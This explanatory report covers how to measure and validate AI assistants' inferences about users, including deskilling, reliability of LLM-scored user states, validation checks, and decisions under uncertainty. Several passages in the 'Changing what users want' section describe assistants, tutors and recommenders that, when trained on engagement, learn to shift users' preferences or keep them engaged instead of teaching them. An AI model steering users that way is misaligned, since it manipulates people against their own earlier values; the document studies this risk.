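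A single score is not enough even when a person is tested without the assistant, because help can leave them better at some things and worse at others. Vicente and colleagues had medical students practise diagnosis with a simulated AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of case. When these students later worked alone, they got 26% of such cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had practised without AI. On the other cases, they made slightly fewer errors than those who had practised without AI.

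A second study of medical students, by Cabitza and Vicente, shows how an unaided test can mislead. Some students received only AI advice, while others also learnt after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Both groups later worked unaided on cases that included some following a hidden rule, for which the correct answer was always "positive". On those cases the feedback group was right 56% of the time and the advice-only group 48%. On the remaining cases the feedback group was less accurate, at 74% compared with 78%. The feedback may have taught students the rule, or it may have lowered their threshold for answering "positive", like user H's threshold for flagging an answer.

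### Changing what users want

The same equations apply to values, with preferences as the state. Suppose a user would choose a short answer over a long one half the time, but an assistant wrongly estimates 80% and gives her only short answers. If her preference moves a fifth of the way towards what she receives each month, she will choose short answers 87% of the time after six months. If the assistant had instead estimated 20% and given her only long answers, she would choose short ones 13% of the time. Either estimate would look accurate by then, even though it was wrong when the assistant made it.

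*Mental AI* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, calls this problem *post-deployment criterion endogeneity*: acting on an inference changes the evidence later used to check it. In its main example, a system infers from a user's language that she is anxious, then frames ambiguous experiences as anxiety and recommends avoiding things. Later, her own reports match the inference more closely. She may have been anxious all along, the advice may have made her anxious, or she may have adopted the system's word for the same feelings. The preprint therefore recommends separately measuring the state itself, how the person interprets it, how she expresses it, and how other people and institutions treat her as a result.

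Tutors create the same problem when they choose the questions. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor that adapts the difficulty of its questions to each student. If a student's share of correct answers rises, she may have improved, the questions may have become easier, or the tutor may have learnt to keep her engaged rather than teach her. Modelling the student's progress together with the tutor's rule for choosing questions would help, but Truong and colleagues regard the general problem as open.

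An assistant can change preferences by accident, as with the short answers, but training can also reward it for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that training a recommender to keep users engaged over a long period rewards it for making their preferences easier to satisfy. The paper proposes training a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. The designers then penalise changes outside a range they consider safe, which could be based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence. This worked in simulations. With real users, the past interactions would have to include enough different recommendations to show what causes the shifts, and the designers would still have to decide which shifts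 are safe.

That decision is difficult even when the assistant knows everything about the user. A user might value a long answer at 5 and a short one at 4, but after months of short answers, value the long one at 3 and the short one at 6. An assistant trained on her later ratings would give her short answers, because it would eventually get a 6 for them, compared with a 5 if it left her preferences alone. By her original values, she would be getting answers worth 4 instead of 5. OpenAI's plan, after the GPT-4o rollback, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction carries this risk.

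*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), models such cases formally, using reward functions that can change over time and that the AI's actions can influence. It shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should do when preferences change, such as satisfying the person's initial preferences or the ones she has at each moment. Each definition either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, for example by discouraging the AI from helping with changes the person would welcome. Better measurement could show how the assistant has changed the user's preferences, but it could not determine which definition to use.

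### Unaided tests, random assignment and delay

An unaided test after ten sessions measures J's skill at 60 and K's at 75, and comparing these scores with their assisted scores gives c. The test does not determine b, because a third user who started at 50 and gained a point per session with or without help would also score 60. All users need the same test, whatever the assistant has inferred about them, or the results will reflect the assistant's choice of questions.

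To find b, the developer can assign help at random. If everyone were like J, users would score 60 on the unaided test after ten sessions with help and 70 after ten without it, a difference of one point per session. But if half of the users were like J and half like K, the helped and unhelped groups would both average 67.5, and help would seem to have no effect. The developer could tell J from K by switching help on and off at random for each person and giving an unaided test after every session, as long as g and b stay constant. *Designing Learning Intervention Studies* derives identifiability conditions for a wider class of hidden Markov models so that researchers can plan such interventions.

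Random assignment can also expose an estimate that confirms itself. Suppose the assistant gives only short answers to a random half of its users and only long ones to the rest, and everyone starts out like the user above. After six months, the first group will choose short answers 87% of the time and the second 13%, a difference the assistant must have caused. To check whether an inference was accurate to begin with, the developer can record it without acting on it for some randomly chosen users, and have someone who hasn't seen the inference assess those users. *Mental AI* notes that a hidden inference can't change what a person reports unless something acts on it.

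Tests can change the user, who may learn from the questions or get tired. Truong and colleagues warn that learning within sessions and change between them may not be separately identifiable. A user who scores 60 at the end of one session and 62 at the end of the next may have lost nothing between sessions and gained 2 points during the second, or lost 3 through forgetting and then gained 5. Testing her at the start of the second session would distinguish these cases, if the extra test taught her little.

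Delayed measurements show whether an effect lasts, but they too need a comparison group. Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who firmly believed a myth about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, belief was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale in the corrected group than in the neutral group. Two months later the difference was 21 points. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* calculates that belief rose by only 6 points in the corrected group and fell by almost 10 in the neutral group, so most of the narrowing came from the neutral group. That fall was perhaps partly because the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time. By then, 12% of the corrected group and 20% of the neutral group had dropped out, so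 both figures are somewhat uncertain.

These methods also disadvantage users, since J loses 20 points whenever she has to work without help. A developer could withhold help only when little is at stake, but users may try less hard in those sessions, so the results may not apply to the work they care about.

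## Checking an estimate and acting on one that stays uncertain

Fitting a model to a user's records always produces an estimate, right or wrong. In the accept-or-check example, an analyst who assumed that users know the assistant's error rate estimated a loss of 10 for both A and B, and nothing in the records contradicted it. Four checks can catch such errors before an assistant acts on them. Further down the table, the checks are harder to carry out, but passing gives stronger evidence that the estimate is right.

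| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recover known values from simulated users | The data could reveal the state if the model is right | Whether the model is right |
| Repeat the measurement | The score is not mostly noise | What the score measures |
| Compare with measures of the same component and of others | The score follows its own component more closely than the others | Errors that all the measures share |
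| Predict behaviour after a change in the assistant | The estimate survives that change | Whether it survives a different one |

### Recovering known values

In *parameter recovery*, the developer picks parameter values for imaginary users, simulates the behaviour the model implies, fits the model to that behaviour and compares the estimates with the original values. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends simulating from a model across the whole range of its parameters.

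A developer could simulate user A with a believed error rate of 2% and a loss of 50, and user B with a believed error rate of 20% and a loss of 5. If only the cost of checking varies, the two simulated records are the same, so no fitting program can return the right values for both. Adding the notice about the true error rate to the simulation solves the problem. The developer learns this before recruiting anyone and without a mathematical proof, which is useful when a model is too complicated to analyse by hand.

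The result depends on which users the developer simulates. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes a common procedure that starts from values fitted to real participants. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* used it for models of how people choose between sooner and later rewards. For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 100 combinations of fitted values and simulated the original experiment 100 times with each. Starting from fitted values keeps the combinations realistic, but it also keeps any bias in the original fit. A developer who had assumed that everyone knows the error rate would simulate only users who believe it is 10%. The method would estimate all of these users' losses correctly, so the developer would not discover that it fails for user A.

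Recovery also can't show that real people behave like the model. The filter that recovered forgetting rates in the T-shaped maze was given the correct form of forgetting from the start. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend testing rival models that could plausibly be right, including one in which people press buttons at random. For an assistant, the equivalent of the random button-presser is a user who accepts everything without reading it. A model that represents only beliefs and stakes would describe her as trusting or indifferent.

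### Repeating the measurement

Many developers now use a language model to score a user's state from a conversation, but the model may score the same conversation differently on a second reading. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, measured how often this happens. They divided 15 customer-service calls into 552 segments and had three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score each segment four times. The 213 metrics covered topics such as engagement, emotion, cognitive style and intention.

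They measured repeatability with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between segments rather than between runs. Only 31 of the 213 metrics reached 0.90 in all three models. Taken separately, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on 46 metrics, GPT-4o audio on 88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 126. However, only four of the personalisation metrics reached 0.90 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with nearly all of them in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models released since then may be more repeatable, but a developer would have to rerun the test after each upgrade to find out.

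Averaging several runs helps. If one run has a reliability of r, the average of k runs has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so four runs raise 0.70 to 0.90. With averaging, 89 metrics passed in all three models. But an assistant that responds in the middle of a conversation may not have time for four runs, and a repeatable score can still depend on the model. Only 19 of the 89 metrics, and 9 of the original 31, had nearly the same values in all three models. An assistant that offers help whenever "frustration" exceeds 7 might therefore help different users after a change of model, even if both models give perfectly repeatable scores.

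### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

Krzemińska and colleagues did not test whether the scores were correct, and repeatability is only weak evidence that they are. Counts and lengths were among the most repeatable metrics in the study. If a developer labelled the length of a user's messages "engagement", the score would repeat perfectly, but it could be wrong for a user who writes long messages because the assistant keeps misunderstanding her.

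Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found that language models' personality scores could be highly repeatable but inaccurate. They had models infer personality from interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the scores with the adults' answers to a short personality questionnaire. When GPT-4o Mini scored conscientiousness three times, its reliability was 1.00, but the correlation with people's own answers was at most about 0.21. Among the three main models tested, the highest correlation for any trait was 0.25. Errors in the questionnaire explain only part of these low correlations. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.6, correcting for its errors would raise 0.25 to 0.32.

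The kind of conversation may matter. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a language model guide a conversation to assess personality, and its estimates had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with the results of a 50-item questionnaire. The study had only 33 participants, so the true correlation behind the lower figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Participants also rated the profiles from the conversation and the questionnaire as equally accurate, but people readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions.

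### Agreement and separation

A score should agree more closely with another measure of the same trait than with measures of something else. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a developer wants to measure expertise and trust. In one method, a language model estimates both from the user's conversations. The other method measures them directly, using a skills test for expertise and the user's stated chance of an error for trust, reversed so that a higher number means more trust.

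| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Expertise by both methods | 0.45 |
| Trust by both methods | 0.40 |
| Expertise from the language model, trust measured directly | 0.20 |
| Trust from the language model, expertise measured directly | 0.15 |
| Expertise and trust, both measured directly | 0.15 |
| Expertise and trust, both from the language model | 0.60 |

The two measures of expertise agree, as do the two measures of trust, and both correlations are higher than those between different components measured by different methods. But the language model's two scores agree with each other more than either agrees with the direct measure of the same component. Expertise and trust are less closely related than this suggests, since their direct measures correlate at only 0.15. The language model is probably reacting to something that affects both scores, such as how confidently the user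 writes, so a developer who used both would be counting it twice.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these criteria to language models playing users with assigned personalities. In 360 tests on one dataset, different measures of the same trait agreed 99% of the time, but only 68% of the tests also met both criteria for separation. Testing only for agreement would have missed nearly all of the failures, which were most common for creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, two traits that are easy to confuse.

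The methods also have to differ enough. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had language models score how much AI could help with various work tasks. Scores from two Claude models had a correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with GPT-4o-mini's scores were 0.41 and 0.31. The study concerns jobs, not users, but it suggests that two models from one family should not count as two methods, because similar AI annotators provide little independent evidence. Prompt wording matters too. The paper's breakdown attributes 22% of the variation to prompts and 14% to tasks, although its abstract describes differences between tasks as outweighing the effect of the prompt. Part of that 22% may come from one prompt that deliberately asked the opposite question.

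### Predicting what happens after a change

A structural model is supposed to predict what users will do when the assistant changes, so the most relevant test is to change the assistant. The developer fits the model to data from before the change, writes down its predictions, and compares them with what users do afterwards. The notice about the error rate is such a test for user A, because it exposes wrong values that fitted the old records perfectly.

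One successful prediction is consistent with many possible values of the loss. At an error rate of 10% and a checking cost of 2, anyone with a loss above 20 will check. If the developer raises the cost to 4 and A still checks, A's loss must be above 40.

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a similar problem. They asked 54 people what they thought about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and how their opinions would change under new conditions, such as cameras keeping footage for only two days. The participants also explained their reasoning in interviews with a chatbot. Language models then used the interviews to predict the opinions and the changes.

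| Accuracy | Current beliefs | Beliefs under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own consistency after 14 days | 85% | 86% |
| Best language model | 78% | 69% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 66% | 58% |

The best model closed 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency for current beliefs, but only 38% for changed ones. Longer interviews seemed to help with current beliefs but made almost no difference for changed ones. The models often failed to predict that an opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether an opinion would change 49% of the time, and about the direction of change 89% of the time. This is a problem for a developer planning a change to an assistant, because the model will tend to predict that users will carry on as before.

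Li and colleagues also swapped the interviews given to GPT-4o. Its accuracy on changed beliefs was 63% with the person's own interview on the topic, 45% with the same person's interview on another topic, and 39% with someone else's. Random guessing achieved 43%. The model was therefore using what the person had said about the topic, not a general understanding of how they think. Similarly, an estimate drawn from a lawyer's questions about contracts may be no help in predicting how she handles tax.

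These results concern people's guesses about how they would react, and the consistency figures come from only 13 people. They are still closer to the test a developer needs than a comparison with a personality questionnaire would be.

### Shuffling the labels

When adding an inferred state improves predictions, the state itself may not be the reason. *Beyond the Click* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) used language models to label what users were thinking in about 51,000 sessions of web search, programming questions and film ratings. The six labels came from a theory that compares looking for information to looking for food. "Poor scent", for example, means that the current results don't match what the user needs.

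The labels matched those of human experts 92.4% of the time on 500 sessions, but Zerhoudi and Granitzer had tuned their prompts on the same sessions, so agreement on new sessions is probably lower. The experts were also interpreting the logs, so agreement with them does not establish what the users thought.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer then trained three networks to predict users' behaviour, one without the labels, one with them, and one with each session's labels shuffled.

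| Data | Average gain over no labels | Average gain over shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.5% | −0.4% |
| Web searches (AOL) | 0.8% | −0.1% |

Without the shuffled labels, the result for film ratings would look like good evidence that the system had inferred something about users' minds. Shuffled labels also produce gains, which Zerhoudi and Granitzer attribute to giving the network any extra input. Another possible explanation is that shuffled labels still carry information about the session. Shuffling within a session doesn't change how often each label occurs, so a session with many "success" labels still looks successful. In the film data, a high rating was itself a sign of "success", so the labels could help by repeating the ratings. The labelling system also had access to the whole session, including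 the events that the network had to predict.

Swapping labels between users, as Li and colleagues did with interviews, would be a stricter control. Labelling each event using only what came before it would remove the other problem.

### Acting on a range

An estimate can pass all four checks and still be a range. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes decisions under uncertainty, where the data identify the answer but the sample is limited, from decisions under ambiguity, where the data only narrow the possible answers. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that people can make reasonable decisions without first choosing among the theories that fit the data.

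Suppose an assistant can give a short answer or a stepwise one, and doesn't know whether the user is a novice or an expert. It could also ask a question that reliably reveals which she is and then give the better answer, but the question takes her time, which counts as a loss of 1. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best answer for that user.

| Choice | Payoff for a novice | Payoff for an expert | Worst regret |
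|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Stepwise answer | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Ask, then give the better answer | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If asking is impossible, the stepwise answer has a smaller worst-case regret than the short answer, 2 compared with 6. A developer who chooses on this basis doesn't need to estimate how common novices are, but ignoring an available estimate may lead to a worse result on average. If only 5% of users are novices, the short answer is worth 6.75 on average and the stepwise answer 5.15.

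With q as the chance that the user is a novice, the average payoffs are

short: 7 − 5q, stepwise: 5 + 3q, asking: 6 + q.

The stepwise answer beats the short one when q is above 25%, but asking beats both when q is between 17% and 50%. The short answer is best below that range, and the stepwise answer is best above it.

The developer therefore doesn't need to know q exactly. In an earlier example, an imperfect panel of AI annotators put the share of specialists between 25% and 44%. If everyone else counts as a novice, q is between 56% and 75%, and the stepwise answer is best across that whole range. If q is instead between 10% and 40%, the best choice depends on its exact value. Asking then falls at most 0.4 short of the best choice, while the stepwise answer can fall 1.2 short and the short answer 1.4.

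Real questions are less reliable. If the answer is right 80% of the time for both novices and experts, asking is not the best choice at any value of q. Asking helps most at q = 25%, and even there the answer has to be right more than 83% of the time to justify asking. Self-ratings as weakly related to test scores as those in the AI-literacy studies would probably be right much less often than that.

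### Varying the assumptions

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, which are themselves estimates. A *sensitivity analysis* varies the doubtful numbers to see whether the decision changes. Suppose the expert is in a hurry, so a stepwise answer is worth only 1 to her. The stepwise answer then beats the short one only when q is above 50%. With q between 56% and 75%, the stepwise answer is still better than the short one, but asking beats both until q reaches 83%. The developer's earlier conclusion that asking was unnecessary therefore depended on experts not minding the extra steps very much.

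The same analysis works for assumptions about psychology. Three assumptions about user A gave losses of 10, 20 and 50 from the same behaviour. Checking costs 2 and is worthwhile only if the loss is above 20, so a developer would recommend it under the third assumption but not under the first. The developer should report that the recommendation depends on the assumption, instead of reporting one of the three figures as A's loss.

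Manski calls reporting exact conclusions from weakly supported assumptions "incredible certitude". He also objects to choosing the simplest explanation that fits, because he knows of no serious grounds for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. If there is no single fact about what the user values, the assistant has to keep its estimate as a range. It can then look for a choice that is acceptable at both ends of the range, or leave the choice to the user.

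### Inferring no more than the decision needs

An assistant could infer a user's expertise from her old conversations instead of asking her. This takes none of her time, but she loses some privacy. Perfect knowledge of her expertise would add at most 1.5 to the average payoff, at q = 25%, and between 0.5 and 0.9 if q is from 56% to 75%. If the loss of privacy matters more to her than that, the inference isn't worth making. By Marschak's rule, her mood and personality are irrelevant to this decision, although the same conversations might reveal something about both.

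Telling users that a system is making such inferences can make the inferences less accurate. Krzemińska and colleagues review research in which people who knew that a system was analysing them changed how they communicated, sometimes to make a better impression. They also cite evidence that personalisation based on data people don't know they are revealing can erode trust. A developer who keeps the inferences secret may get more natural conversations, but takes away the user's chance to object. Inferring less reduces both the inaccuracy that disclosure can cause and the problems with secrecy.

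Stored inferences can also remain available after they have served their purpose. Zerhoudi and Granitzer labelled web searches from a log that AOL released in 2006. Reporters had identified one of the searchers from that log. Zerhoudi and Granitzer acknowledge its privacy problems and used an anonymised version, but they published labels for 22,039 of its sessions. If someone identified a searcher again, they would learn what she had looked for and what a language model had inferred about her state of mind, correctly or not.

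Sometimes the assistant can avoid the inference by giving everyone the short answer with a button that shows the steps. Suppose using the button lowers a novice's payoff by 1, so that she gets 7 if she uses it and 2 if she doesn't. When a quarter of users are novices, the button does better than asking as long as more than 40% of the novices use it. When 60% of users are novices, at least 93% of them would have to use it to match giving everyone the stepwise answer, and some novices won't realise they need the steps.
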